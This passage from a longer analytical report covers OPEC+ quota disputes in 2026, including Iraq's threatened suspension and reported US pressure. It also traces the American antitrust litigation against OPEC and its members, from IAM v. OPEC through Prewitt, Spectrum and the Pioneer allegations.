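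When ministers met online on 29 November, Iraq held up approval of the assessments. According to Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026), OPEC+ gave countries that wanted more talks with the consultants until the end of March 2027 and postponed the decision on baselines to 6 June 2027, or earlier if the market allowed. OPEC+ statements usually list quotas, but this one gave none for 2027. Delegates said the existing quotas would continue through March 2027.

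Before the meeting, senior Iraqi officials considered suspending Iraq's membership if OPEC kept refusing it a higher quota, then telephoned Saudi officials, who turned down the request, according to a senior Iraqi energy official quoted in Ya Libnan's *Iraq denies intention to suspend OPEC membership, Reuters* (2026). On 30 November three people told Reuters that Iraq was considering suspension or withdrawal, and the energy official said it leaned towards suspension.

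The oil ministry denied it the same day, calling the disagreement over capacity "purely technical" and saying there was no dispute with Saudi Arabia. *Iraq Reaffirms OPEC Commitment* (Lee, 2026) reported the same position on 2 December. Two days later OPEC (2026) published an article by its secretary general on what an oil market without OPEC could mean.

The threat could still be serious despite the denial, because officials may have discussed leaving without deciding to do it. But it is less credible than a threat from an expanding country with many idle wells, as the Emirates were, because Iraq already produces close to its limit and has less to gain. If Iraq left and raised production from 4.27 to 5.2 million barrels a day, its oil income would rise only if the price fell by less than 18 percent. For the Emirates, going from 3.4 to 4.85 million, the limit was about 30 percent. Officials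 at Iraq's oil ministry and its state oil marketer also argue that membership gives the country influence and supports the price.

### American pressure

Governments outside the group also influenced these decisions. The Trump administration encouraged Iraq and Venezuela to consider leaving OPEC in 2026 and stopped Venezuela from paying its annual dues, according to ten people quoted in Reuters' *US pushed Venezuela, Iraq to consider leaving OPEC, sources say* (2026). American officials wanted more production and investment in both countries, and some worried that OPEC limits would eventually hinder this. ExxonMobil and Chevron were planning new projects in Iraq.

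The United States could put particular pressure on Venezuela because it controlled the country's access to state funds. That summer, the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, persuaded the administration not to press further. After talks with American officials, Iraq's prime minister, Ali Faleh al-Zaidi, raised the idea of leaving OPEC at a government meeting. His oil ministry persuaded him to stay and consider asking for a higher quota instead.

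Iraq's ministry says no country pressed it to suspend its membership or withdraw. The Reuters account, based on ten anonymous sources, describes encouragement in Iraq's case and much stronger measures in Venezuela's, so the ministry's statement does not quite contradict it. Iraq's quota dispute also had its own causes, dating back to at least 2016.

In 2026 the federal government was encouraging producers to abandon their limits, although in 1935 it had helped Texas limit production by stopping shipments of hot oil. American companies stood to gain from new fields in Iraq and Venezuela, and the president had long accused OPEC of keeping prices too high.

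### Quotas during the war

Most Gulf producers have pumped less than their quotas since the war began because they could not ship their oil. The table shows how quickly they fell below quota, using Argus estimates in millions of barrels a day.

| Country | Output, February 2026 | Output, March 2026 | Target, March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saudi Arabia | 10.88 | 7.00 | 10.10 |
| Iraq | 4.23 | 1.70 | 4.27 |
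| United Arab Emirates | 3.53 | 1.90 | 3.41 |
| Kuwait | 2.59 | 1.17 | 2.58 |
| Russia | 9.00 | 9.32 | 9.57 |
| Kazakhstan | 1.44 | 1.92 | 1.57 |
| Algeria | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Oman | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

In March, the nine OPEC members with targets together produced 8.65 million barrels a day less than their targets, but the shortfall was involuntary. In February, Saudi Arabia had produced almost 800,000 barrels a day more than its March target. Countries that could still export are a better guide to discipline, and their record was mixed. Algeria and Oman were close to their targets, while Kazakhstan was 22 percent over.

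The war has also made capacity harder to assess. An undamaged well that is closed because tankers cannot leave the Gulf should count if it can restart within 90 days. But Flowers and colleagues think the Emirates may need up to six months to return to its earlier output after the strait reopens. If other Gulf producers recover as slowly, a strict reading of the rule would exclude some of their capacity. Russia has a similar problem because Ukraine has been attacking its oil installations. In October, Russia produced 8.4 million barrels a day against a quota of almost 10 million. Jorge Leon, an analyst at the consultancy Rystad Energy, observed that every country with a shortfall can credibly call it temporary.

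Leon expected OPEC+ to enter 2027 producing over 2 million barrels a day less than its quotas allowed, while the market had a surplus of 1.5 million, so even a large cut in quotas might remove little oil.

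## The machinists' union sues OPEC: IAM v. OPEC, 1978 to 1982

On 28 December 1978 the International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers (IAM), an American trade union, sued OPEC and its thirteen member countries in federal court in Los Angeles to stop them from fixing the price of oil. The union, which had more than 900,000 members according to Williams in *OPEC's Status Under U.S. Antitrust Law*, complained that OPEC had made gasoline more expensive.

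The union sued under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which bans agreements that restrain trade. American courts treat price fixing as illegal in itself, so a plaintiff who proves that competitors agreed on a price doesn't have to prove that the price was unreasonable. OPEC announced its prices publicly, so the agreement looked easy to prove. The union asked the court for three times its losses, as antitrust law allows, and for an injunction to stop the countries from fixing prices.

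The union sued over prices because OPEC had no formal quotas in 1978. Members agreed on an official price, and each government decided how much oil to produce. But producers cannot keep a price high for long unless some of them limit production, so the judges soon had to consider who controlled the supply.

### A trial without defendants

None of the thirteen countries answered the suit, but they could still win. A court can often rule by default against an American company that ignores a lawsuit. Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, a plaintiff suing a foreign country that doesn't respond must still prove its claim with evidence that satisfies the court. Judge A. Andrew Hauk also had to check whether the countries were immune, because if they were, he had no power to hear the case.

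Hauk still wanted to hear the other side, so in June 1979 he issued eighteen questions and invited answers from the defendants, the federal government, every state's attorney general and anyone else who knew the subject. He received eleven briefs, most of which supported the union. The attorneys general of seventeen states urged him not to dismiss the case, including the attorney general of Texas, the state whose prorationing OPEC's founders had used as their model.

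Two groups argued for dismissal. One was Concerned Black Americans in Support of Africa and the Middle East. The other was a business committee of the Indonesian Chamber of Commerce. The committee's lawyers included Antonin Scalia, then a law professor in Chicago and later a Supreme Court justice. The federal government did not reply.

The hearing began on 20 August 1979 and ran for four days, sometimes until 11:30 at night. The union brought three experts, but Hauk was dissatisfied with them and appointed two of his own. They were Morris Adelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the economist who had criticised Texas for protecting its marginal wells, and Philip Verleger of Yale, who had recently worked at the Treasury. Hauk wrote in his opinion, *Intern. Ass'n of Machinists v. Org'n of Petroleum* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1979), that he had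 relied on these two completely. That gave them great influence in a trial where no defendant was present to question them, though Adelman's evidence was unfavourable to OPEC.

Hauk dismissed OPEC itself from the case at the outset. The 1976 law covered foreign states, and OPEC was not a state. Another law covered international organisations, but only those in which the United States took part. The union conceded that it could not legally serve OPEC with papers, so only the thirteen countries remained as defendants.

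Hauk had already rejected the claim for damages. In *Illinois Brick* (1977), the Supreme Court had ruled that normally only someone who buys directly from a price fixer can recover damages. OPEC's members sold crude oil at their own ports, and by Hauk's count the union was eight steps removed from them, after shippers, resellers, refiners and distributors. To calculate the union's loss, a court would have had to work out how much of the higher price each seller had passed on. With eight sellers, a $1 increase would cost the final buyer 43 cents if each seller passed on 90 percent of the increase it paid, but only 17 cents if each passed on 80 percent.

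The union replied that federal rules let oil companies pass on the cost of crude dollar for dollar. Hauk pointed out that companies could save up these increases and charge them later, when market conditions allowed, which made them hard to trace. But he let the union keep seeking an injunction, since a court can order someone to stop fixing prices without dividing damages among buyers.

### Why Hauk treated oil pricing as an act of government

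American courts once refused to hear almost any suit against a foreign state without its consent. As governments went into business, this rule let them break contracts with impunity. In 1952 the State Department adopted a narrower rule that gave states immunity for public acts but not commercial ones. For the next 24 years the department often told courts whether to grant immunity, and foreign governments could lobby the department. The 1976 law wrote the narrower rule into statute and had judges decide when immunity applied.

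The union relied on the law's exception for commercial activity. A state loses its immunity if, for example, something it does abroad in connection with a commercial activity has a direct effect in the United States. To decide whether an activity is commercial, a court has to look at its nature and ignore its purpose. A government that buys furniture for an embassy has a public purpose, but anyone can buy furniture, so the seller can sue if the government doesn't pay.

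The result of this test depends on how a judge describes the activity. Scalia pointed out in his brief that "hiring employees" sounds like something any company does, but only a government employs diplomats or soldiers. He urged Hauk to describe the activity narrowly and to keep American courts out of matters sensitive to foreign countries. Hauk agreed and described OPEC's members as setting "the terms and conditions for the removal of a prime natural resource" from their territory, which he considered a job for governments.

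Adelman's testimony helped Hauk reach this description. "Control of supply is the essence of monopoly," Adelman wrote, and price fixing is the result. He attributed most of the rise in crude prices since 1970 to limits on output. The union could have used this as proof of a cartel, but Hauk concluded that production was the heart of the case and that each nation was entitled to control its own oil production.

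Hauk found support in a 1962 United Nations resolution, which the United States voted for, recognising that peoples and nations have permanent sovereignty over their natural resources. He also cited five later resolutions as evidence that the United States had repeatedly accepted this principle. But Sturcken (1980), in *IAM v. OPEC*, observes that the United States had voted against these or abstained. In any case, a country's right to control its own oil does not obviously include a right to agree on the price with twelve other countries.

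### The comparison with Texas

Hauk argued that American governments had done much the same as OPEC's members. He began with California, which had restricted the sale of raisins to keep up their price. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply to this programme because it was an act of government.

He then turned to the East Texas oil field, state prorationing and the Connally Hot Oil Act. According to Hauk, the states had limited production "in order to maintain and stabilize prices", and the federal government had made their limits effective. He thought Americans could hardly deny that limiting oil production was a governmental activity when their own governments had done it.

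His history was broadly correct. He wrote that oil sold for more than $3 a barrel elsewhere while Texas oil sold for 10 cents. The $3 figure is hard to reconcile with the $1.10 that Texas producers had received before the glut. But he was more candid about the purpose of prorationing than Ernest Thompson of the Railroad Commission, who had denied any concern with price.

The comparison has a weakness because Texas was limiting privately owned wells, which only a government can do. By 1979 OPEC's members owned much of their oil industries, and Sturcken lists Iran, Iraq and Kuwait as owning all of theirs. The members were therefore largely limiting sales of their own oil, as any company can do with its own product.

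Hauk answered that these governments had set the terms for extracting oil through taxes and royalties long before they owned any oil companies, and that buying the companies gave them a new way to do the same thing. He compared them to a country that owns an airline, which acts as a business when it sells tickets but as a government when it regulates its airspace. The comparison is more convincing for a government that restricts a foreign company, as Libya had restricted Occidental in 1970, than for one that tells its own company what to charge.

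The union also argued that even if each country could control its own oil, thirteen countries that agreed on a price were engaging in commerce. Hauk called it "ridiculous" to suggest that countries changed the nature of an activity by agreeing on how to carry it out. In antitrust law, however, an agreement often makes otherwise legal conduct illegal. A company may raise its price on its own, for example, but it breaks the law if it agrees with a competitor to do so.

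In Hauk's defence, he was deciding whether the activity was governmental, and a governmental activity does not become commercial just because two governments agree on it. But neither California's raisin programme nor the Texas orders depended on an agreement among sovereign states.

Hauk's last piece of American evidence was a set of antitrust settlements from November 1960, two months after OPEC's founding. They allowed large American oil companies to fix prices and limit output abroad when a foreign government's law required it. He took this to mean that the U.S. government implicitly accepted such controls as sovereign acts. The settlements show that the U.S. government was unwilling to punish companies for obeying foreign law, but they don't show whether anyone could sue the governments that made the law.

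### States as "persons" and the cause of the price rise

Hauk gave two further reasons for dismissing the suit, in case he was wrong about immunity. The first was that the Sherman Act applies to every "person" who joins an illegal agreement, and it lists corporations and associations as persons but not states. He had warned the union early in the hearing that this bothered him, according to *Oil price suit fails* (1979) in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. In *Parker* the Supreme Court had found no sign that Congress meant the law to restrain American states, and Hauk thought the same was true of foreign states.

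Hauk had to distinguish his case from *Pfizer v. India* (1978), in which the Supreme Court had recently allowed foreign governments to sue as "persons" under the antitrust laws. He reasoned that a government that sues has chosen to come to court, while forcing one to appear as a defendant would interfere with foreign policy. He concluded that foreign governments, like American states, could sue under these laws but could not be sued.

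Sturcken calls this a double standard, because governments benefited from the antitrust laws without having to obey them. He accepts that Congress probably was not thinking of foreign governments when it passed the Sherman Act, but argues that courts should interpret the act broadly now that governments trade on a large scale. The earlier cases supported Hauk, although no foreign government had been a defendant in the two main ones.

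His second reason was that the union had not shown that OPEC caused the rise in gasoline prices. He blamed a shortage of refineries, federal rules on prices and distribution, limits on lead in gasoline, an unexpected jump in consumption in late 1978 and the loss of Iranian oil. He cited economists who believed that expensive gasoline had pushed up the price of crude, rather than the reverse. The union had also failed to show that any gasoline it bought was made from OPEC's oil.

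This is the weakest part of Hauk's opinion. In late 1973 OPEC raised its price from about $5 to $11.65 a barrel. A barrel holds 42 gallons, so that increase alone added about 16 cents to the cost of a gallon of imported crude. Williams considers it indisputable that OPEC's agreements made fuel more expensive in the United States. It also matters little where the union's gasoline came from, since a higher world oil price tends to raise the price of gasoline made from any crude. Hauk had a stronger case about 1979, when the revolution in Iran had reduced supply and federal distribution rules made the shortage worse.

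Before dismissing the suit, the judge praised the union for bringing it and criticised the federal government at length for its energy policy.

### The Ninth Circuit takes a different route

The union appealed. This time OPEC's members took part, with Scalia as one of their lawyers. On 6 July 1981 three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the dismissal without adopting Hauk's reasons. Their opinion, *International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers v. Organization of Petroleum Exporting Countries* (1981), relies on the act of state doctrine, under which American courts do not judge the validity of a foreign state's official acts on its own territory. Hauk had asked about the doctrine in his list of questions, and Scalia had argued for it in his first brief, but Hauk had not based his decision on it.

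Sovereign immunity protects a foreign state from being sued, while the act of state doctrine protects its government's decisions from judgment even when it is not a party to the case. In *Hunt v. Mobil* (1977), for example, an oil producer sued other oil companies over events that led Libya to nationalise his concession. Libya was not a defendant, so immunity did not apply, but the companies still won because the court would have had to examine why Libya had acted as it did.

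Immunity comes from international law, and Congress has written it into a statute. American judges developed the act of state doctrine because the Constitution leaves foreign policy mainly to the president and Congress. A court has no power over an immune state, but when it applies the act of state doctrine, it declines to hear a case that it may have the power to hear.

The act of state doctrine let the appeals judges avoid the difficult question of whether OPEC's agreement was ordinary price fixing. The union had argued that it was. Controlling natural resources was the agreement's purpose, the union said, and the 1976 law required courts to ignore purpose. Under the act of state doctrine, the judges could consider why a government had acted, and they thought OPEC's members were acting in the public interest because their countries depended almost entirely on oil.

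The appeals judges were mainly concerned about foreign policy. A president can bargain with other governments, impose sanctions or wait for a better moment, whereas a court has to deal with a case when somebody brings it. If the court had granted an injunction, an American judge would have been ordering thirteen governments to change how they profited from their own oil. That could have insulted countries Washington was trying to stay on good terms with.

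A ruling in OPEC's favour could also have caused trouble, because if Congress or the president later condemned the price fixing, OPEC's members could have replied that an American court had found it legal. The judges therefore had reason to avoid ruling either way.

The Ninth Circuit also found no broad international agreement that cartels, royalties or limits on production were wrong. This mattered because the Supreme Court had said in *Sabbatino* (1964), a case about property that Cuba had seized, that judges have more reason to rule on a question when countries broadly agree on the law. A footnote lists examples from the outside briefs of governments restricting output: the Connally Hot Oil Act, American payments to farmers not to grow wheat, and Japan's limits on making televisions and cars.

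### Why the commercial exception did not help the union

The union hoped that the judges would recognise a commercial exception to the act of state doctrine, like the one for immunity. *Dunhill v. Cuba* (1976) offered some support. In that case, the Supreme Court ruled against Cuba, which had refused to return money that cigar importers had paid by mistake. Justice White wrote that a purely commercial act does not count as an act of state, but he did not have a majority for that part of his opinion.

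The federal government had supported the importers in that case. Its brief warned that if the doctrine covered commercial acts, immunity would return "through the back door", because a state that lost its immunity by trading could still escape judgment. Scalia argued the government's case before the Supreme Court, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday*. Five years later he persuaded the Ninth Circuit to apply the doctrine to oil.

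The appeals judges accepted that a purely commercial act might fall outside the act of state doctrine, but they did not think OPEC's pricing was purely commercial. They also did not think the 1976 law had changed the doctrine. Congress had created a commercial exception to immunity, but the committee that prepared the law had said it did not need to address acts of state. The judges concluded that the doctrine could still apply when a government's activity had a commercial side.

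### Is selling oil an act of government?

Sturcken, writing about Hauk's decision before the appeal, thought OPEC's activity was plainly commercial. Congress's report on the 1976 law had given a state-owned mineral extraction company as an example of a commercial enterprise. OPEC's members owned such companies and were also building refineries and tanker fleets. They had replaced the big oil companies, and a price agreement among those companies would have been considered commercial.

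He also accuses Hauk of misreading the law's purpose. Hauk thought Congress wanted judges to stay away from matters sensitive to foreign countries. According to the report, which Hauk quoted, Congress had moved decisions about immunity from the State Department to the courts so that judges would make them "on purely legal grounds". If so, the sensitivity of oil was a poor reason for granting immunity.

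The critics have the better argument on immunity. A government that agrees on a price with other sellers is acting as a seller, even though limiting how much oil companies may extract is regulation. The Supreme Court moved towards this view in a 1992 opinion by Scalia. The best defence of Hauk is that OPEC's members could not fix the price without controlling output, and in several member countries that still meant giving orders to foreign companies.

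Sturcken is less persuasive when he argues that international law opposed cartels. He cites the Havana Charter, drafted by representatives of 53 countries in 1947 and 1948, which contained rules against fixing prices and limiting production. The United States Senate never acted on it. He also cites a United Nations charter of 1974, but it recognised the right of countries to form organisations of commodity producers. His examples better support the Ninth Circuit's view that countries disagreed about cartels.

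Williams agrees with the union about immunity but still thinks the courts were right to dismiss the suit. The union had relied on a case in which an American golf cart maker sued a Polish state exporter, and the judge suggested that a government that goes into business might lose the protection of the act of state doctrine. Williams replies that the golf cart case posed no risk of a diplomatic crisis, whereas thirteen oil exporters would take offence at an American injunction even if their activity counted as commercial under American law.

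This is a fair prediction, but it has the odd consequence that a small cartel of governments could face trial, while one large enough to affect the world economy could not. The usual answer is that the president and Congress have better ways than a lawsuit to deal with a large cartel. Here, though, they had not asked the courts to leave the matter to them. The appeals judges interpreted their inaction as deliberate restraint, while Hauk suspected that the executive was hoping "this storm would blow over".

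### Whose territory?

The act of state doctrine covers what a government does within its own territory. OPEC's ministers often met elsewhere, in cities such as Geneva and Vienna, and the union was complaining about prices in the United States. Under the Sherman Act, the agreement itself is the offence. The offence therefore arguably took place outside the members' territory, where the doctrine should not have protected it. The appeals judges quoted the territorial rule but did not discuss where OPEC's members had made their agreement.

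The strongest reply is that an OPEC decision has no effect until each government carries it out at home. In 1965 Libya supported a production programme in conference and then ignored it. The wells and export terminals were on the members' own soil, and as Hauk noted, buyers took ownership of the oil at the exporting country's port. To enforce an injunction, an American court would have had to interfere with decisions each government made within its borders. Hauk had ruled out damages before the trial. The reply would have been weaker against a claim for damages, because a court could have made a country pay for the effects of an agreement without telling it how to run its oil industry.

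A court might also have found that the price fixing broke American law without declaring any government's orders invalid in its own country. Transnational Litigation Blog treats these as separate questions and points out that in 1990 the Supreme Court, again in an opinion by Scalia, limited the act of state doctrine to cases where a court must decide whether such orders are valid. In 1981 the Ninth Circuit applied a looser version, which let judges weigh the likely effect on foreign relations.

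### What the courts decided

The Ninth Circuit refused to decide whether OPEC's price fixing was lawful, and it left open most of the questions that Hauk had answered.

| Question | District court, 1979 | Ninth Circuit, 1981 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could an indirect buyer claim damages? | No | Left open |
| Were the countries immune? | Yes | Left open |
| Could a foreign state be a "person" who breaks the Sherman Act? | No | Left open |
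| Had OPEC caused the rise in gasoline prices? | Not proved | No ruling |
| Did the act of state doctrine bar the suit? | No ruling | Yes |
| Was the price fixing lawful? | The Sherman Act did not apply to foreign states | Declined to decide |

In 1982 the Supreme Court refused to hear the union's appeal, as Whittemore records in *International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers v. Organization of Petroleum Exporting Countries*. The refusal left the Ninth Circuit's decision in place but did not mean that the justices agreed with it. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning bound federal courts only in its own region, mainly the western states.

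OPEC adopted its first formal quotas the same year, so neither court had considered them. The appeals judges described OPEC as having a system of production limits that its members adopted unanimously, but no such system existed when the union sued. The judges' reasoning would probably have protected quotas even more strongly than prices, because an order on how much oil a government could extract from its own land would interfere with its control of its territory more directly than an order on price.

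## Later lawsuits and bills against oil quotas

In the early 1990s the Supreme Court narrowed both rules that had protected OPEC's members from the machinists' union's lawsuit. Antonin Scalia, who had argued for those members as a lawyer, wrote both opinions for a unanimous court. Yet every later attempt to sue OPEC has failed, according to Transnational Litigation Blog. OPEC proved almost impossible to serve with a lawsuit, and when petrol retailers sued oil companies instead, judges gave another reason for not deciding the case.

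### A bribe in Nigeria

The U.S. Supreme Court case *W. S. Kirkpatrick & Co. v. Environmental Tectonics Corp.* (1990) arose from a contract to build a medical centre at a Nigerian air force base. Kirkpatrick, an American company, won the contract by paying a 20 percent "commission", which went to Nigerian officials as bribes. A losing bidder sued for damages, and Kirkpatrick replied that the act of state doctrine barred the suit because proving the bribes would embarrass Nigeria and could disturb American foreign policy.

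The justices let the suit go ahead. Scalia wrote that the doctrine requires American courts to treat a foreign government's official acts on its own territory as valid, so it applies only when the outcome of a case depends on whether such an act is valid. The losing bidder wanted money from its rival and did not need the contract cancelled. Its evidence might also have shown that the contract was unlawful in Nigeria, but nobody had asked the court to decide that.

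The federal government had urged the justices to let courts dismiss other cases that might offend foreign states. The justices refused, thereby rejecting the kind of reasoning that the Ninth Circuit had used in the OPEC case in 1981. This is still the Supreme Court's latest ruling on the doctrine, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on the Act of State Doctrine*.

Suppose Saudi Arabia agrees with other exporters to cut output and then orders its state company, Saudi Aramco, to pump less. An American refiner that buys 100,000 barrels a day from Aramco pays $3 a barrel more for a year, or about $110 million, and sues for three times that amount. The order to Aramco is the official act, but the refiner claims that the agreement behind it broke American law. Under the ruling, a judge can therefore accept that the order was binding in Saudi Arabia and still award damages.

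An injunction is harder to reconcile with the doctrine. If the refiner asked the court to stop the cut, the judge would be telling Saudi Arabia to disregard an order that the court had to treat as valid. Transnational Litigation Blog argues that the doctrine would no longer bar even the union's suit, and notes that the Second Circuit recently rejected it as a defence to antitrust claims involving Haiti's government. That seems right for damages, but by the time of its trial the union could seek only an injunction.

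### A bond from Argentina

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled on sovereign immunity in *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover, Inc.* (1992). Argentina had issued bonds in the 1980s as part of a plan to stabilise its currency. When the bonds fell due in 1986, Argentina lacked the dollars to pay and postponed repayment by decree. Two Panamanian companies and a Swiss bank, which together held $1.3 million of the bonds, refused the new terms and sued in New York.

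Argentina said it had issued the bonds to manage its currency, which only a government does. Scalia answered that the reason was irrelevant. A government's activity is commercial when the government acts like a private participant in a market instead of regulating it, and private companies issue bonds too.

In 1979, Judge Hauk treated OPEC's pricing as control over a natural resource rather than as commercial activity. Transnational Litigation Blog argues that *Weltover* forbids this, and that limiting production is commercial because private companies can do it too.

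Whether immunity applies may depend on the OPEC+ country. Saudi Arabia owns Aramco, while Kazakhstan has to give orders to a consortium led by Chevron, so Kazakhstan would have the stronger claim to immunity for the order itself. A plaintiff would reply that it was suing over the agreement with other exporters, which looks more like a deal between sellers.

The refiner would also have to show that the cut had a "direct effect" in the United States. In Argentina's case, the effect was that money due at a New York bank never arrived. A refiner in Texas that pays more for Saudi crude can point to a similar effect, while a motorist who pays more after several companies have passed on the increase has a weaker case. The refiner would not be subject to the rule against damages for indirect buyers, which had defeated the union's claim for money. Refiners therefore have the best legal claim, but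 they depend on OPEC's members for supplies and have the most to lose by suing them.

### Serving OPEC in Vienna

The next important suit failed before any of these questions came up. Prewitt Enterprises, which ran a Texaco petrol station in Birmingham, Alabama, sued OPEC in 2000 on behalf of everyone who had indirectly bought OPEC petroleum in the United States since March 1999, when OPEC and four other exporters agreed to cut output.

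According to Judge Barkett's 2003 opinion in *Prewitt Enterprises, Inc. v. Organization of Petroleum Exporting Countries*, the trial court sent the complaint to OPEC's headquarters by registered mail. OPEC's staff signed for it, stamped it "received" and passed it to the secretary general, who decided to do nothing. The trial judge then found against OPEC by default. He ruled that it had organised an illegal conspiracy with its members and the four other countries, and banned it for twelve months from making or carrying out agreements on oil production.

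The judge estimated the harm to American commerce at $80 million to $120 million a day, or $4 to $6 for each of the roughly 20 million barrels the country used daily. The price of oil had risen by about $15 a barrel during 1999, for several reasons, so the estimate is not obviously too high. However, nobody was in court to question it.

OPEC asked the judge to cancel the injunction, arguing that Prewitt had never properly served it with the suit, and the judge agreed. Under American procedural rules, a court cannot serve a foreign organisation by mail if the law of its host country prohibits it. A 1974 agreement between Austria and OPEC, which is part of Austrian law, allows service at OPEC's headquarters only with the secretary general's express consent.

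Prewitt answered that OPEC had clearly received the complaint and chosen to ignore it. The Eleventh Circuit, which hears appeals from Alabama, held that knowing about a suit does not count as legal service. Prewitt also proposed serving OPEC by fax or email, but the judges refused because Austrian law prohibited those methods too. Since OPEC would not consent to service, Prewitt had no way to serve it.

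OPEC's protection is not unusual. The Organization of American States has a similar agreement with the United States, and the United Nations' food agency has one with its host country. But most organizations with these agreements do not coordinate the sale of a commodity.

The activist group Freedom Watch ran into the same obstacle when it sued OPEC over petrol prices. *Case of the Day* (2013), a report on the legal blog Letters Blogatory, attributes the suit's failure to the Austrian rules described in *Prewitt*. The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Freedom Watch, Inc. v. Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries* (2014) reopened the question of whether a judge could authorise another form of service, but the group never got a ruling on OPEC's quotas.

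A plaintiff can avoid the Austrian rules by suing OPEC's members, as the union did, but then has to overcome their immunity. In a footnote, Barkett suggested that members keep their immunity for commercial activities when they act through OPEC, but can lose it when they act individually. That would be an odd result under antitrust law, which is aimed at agreements between sellers. Barkett gave no reasons, and her court did not need to decide the point.

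### Suing the companies instead

American petrol retailers tried to avoid both problems by suing oil companies, including Saudi Aramco, Venezuela's state company and its American subsidiary Citgo, the privately owned Russian company Lukoil, and Motiva, an American refiner then owned jointly by Shell and a Saudi company. Five suits from different parts of the country ended up before one federal judge in Texas, who dismissed them. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissals in *Spectrum Stores Inc. v. Citgo Petroleum Corporation* (2011).

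One group of retailers openly accused Citgo of helping OPEC's members to fix prices by buying their crude, giving them information about the American market and letting its executives attend OPEC meetings. The other group tried to present the conspiracy as one among companies and hardly mentioned governments, but its evidence repeatedly involved them. It cited a pledge by oil-producing nations to cut output by 3.1 million barrels a day, and it repeatedly quoted Rafael Ramírez, who was both head of Venezuela's state oil company and the country's oil minister.

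The judges concluded that both complaints really attacked decisions by governments to limit production, and dismissed them under the political question doctrine, which keeps federal courts out of matters that the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president. The Supreme Court has listed six signs of such a matter, any one of which is enough, and the Fifth Circuit thought all six counted against hearing the case.

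The judges had asked for the federal government's views, which Hauk had not received in 1979, and gave them great weight. The departments of State, Treasury, Energy and Justice warned that the suits could interrupt oil imports, discourage Saudi investment and damage cooperation against terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons. They added that the United States had dealt with oil exporters through diplomacy for more than 35 years. Eleven foreign governments, including Saudi Arabia, Russia and Mexico, also filed briefs against the retailers.

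The judges held in the alternative that the act of state doctrine barred the suits, because any remedy would in effect order governments to change how they used their own oil. They also considered whether an agreement made at an OPEC meeting abroad counts as an act on a member's own territory, a question the Ninth Circuit had not addressed in 1981. They reasoned that a country decides how much of its oil to extract, and carries out that decision, only within its borders.

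This part of the ruling is hard to reconcile with *Kirkpatrick*, which the opinion does not cite. The retailers wanted damages, among other remedies, and a court could have awarded damages without declaring any country's production order invalid. They made this argument when they asked the Supreme Court to take the case, but the Court declined on 3 October 2011, according to SCOTUSblog's *Spectrum Stores, Inc. v. Citgo Petroleum Corp*.

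The political question ruling is harder to attack, since *Kirkpatrick* concerned the act of state doctrine. Still, Scalia had written that courts ordinarily have a duty to decide the cases before them, and had refused to extend that doctrine into vaguer "principles of abstention". The Fifth Circuit reached much the same result using the political question doctrine. Its reasoning also depends on the executive's opposition, so a suit with the president's support would have a better chance.

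The union would probably still lose if it sued today. Its arguments on immunity and the act of state doctrine would be stronger than in 1981, but as an indirect buyer it still could not claim damages, and a judge who followed *Spectrum* would dismiss its other claims as raising a political question. Courts outside the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, do not have to follow *Spectrum*.

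The retailers also alleged that the companies had agreed to restrict refining, some of it in the United States. This claim might have survived, since it concerned conduct on American soil that did not depend on any OPEC quota. But the judges rejected it because the complaint gave no details of such an agreement.

### When a government's order protects a company

A company that limits output may also have a defence known as foreign government compulsion, which applies when a foreign government has ordered it to do what American antitrust law forbids. The defence is meant to spare a company from having to choose which of two governments to disobey. In *Interamerican Refining v. Texaco Maracaibo* (1970), a federal court in Delaware ruled for oil companies accused of boycotting a refiner, because Venezuela had ordered them not to supply it. The antitrust settlements of 1960, which allowed American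 oil companies to obey foreign limits on output, rested on the same principle.

The defence applies only if a government ordered the conduct. In *Hartford Fire* (1993), the Supreme Court let antitrust claims against London insurers go ahead because British law permitted their conduct but did not require it. The order must also concern conduct in the territory of the government that gave it. If Kazakhstan threatened to cancel Chevron's rights unless it cut output at the Tengiz field, Chevron could rely on the defence. The defence would not cover companies that agreed among themselves who would cut after a minister merely asked for help. An OPEC minister has no authority over a well in Texas, so the defence does not protect a company that holds back American oil.

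Companies that seek a foreign government's help can still face antitrust suits. In *Sisal Sales* (1927), which Scalia cited in *Kirkpatrick*, the Supreme Court allowed a case against companies that had obtained favourable legislation from Mexico. American law broadly protects companies that lobby American officials, even for rules that restrict competition. The companies in *Spectrum* also invoked this protection, but the trial judge did not rule on it.

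These limits matter for Scott Sheffield, the Pioneer chief executive who asked the Texas Railroad Commission to restrict output in 2020. That request was an open petition to a regulator, and if the commission had granted it, companies would have been obeying Texas law by cutting output. In May 2024, while reviewing ExxonMobil's purchase of Pioneer, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, alleged that he had also tried to coordinate output with OPEC and other American producers, partly through hundreds of text messages with OPEC officials about prices and production. Sheffield denied wrongdoing.

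The FTC allowed the purchase on the condition that Exxon keep Sheffield off its board. In July 2025, under new leadership, the commission cancelled that condition because it concluded that the original complaint had not shown how the merger broke the law. It did not find that the messages were innocent, and neither the commission nor a court has held a trial on the allegation.

Private plaintiffs had already begun to sue Pioneer and other shale producers in January 2024, accusing them of agreeing to hold back production. A panel of judges brought these cases together in a federal court in New Mexico that August. Because the alleged agreement was among private companies about wells in the United States, the cases don't involve sovereign immunity or a foreign government's orders. The plaintiffs' difficulty is proving that the companies agreed. Shale companies had lost a great deal of money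 by drilling too fast, and investors were urging all of them to spend less, so each might have slowed down independently.

The suits are therefore stronger when they depend less on OPEC. Messages between an American executive and OPEC officials could help show that the shale companies were not acting independently. But if plaintiffs blame their losses on cuts by OPEC's members, the companies can cite *Spectrum* and argue that a court would have to judge governments' decisions.

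### What the NOPEC bills would change

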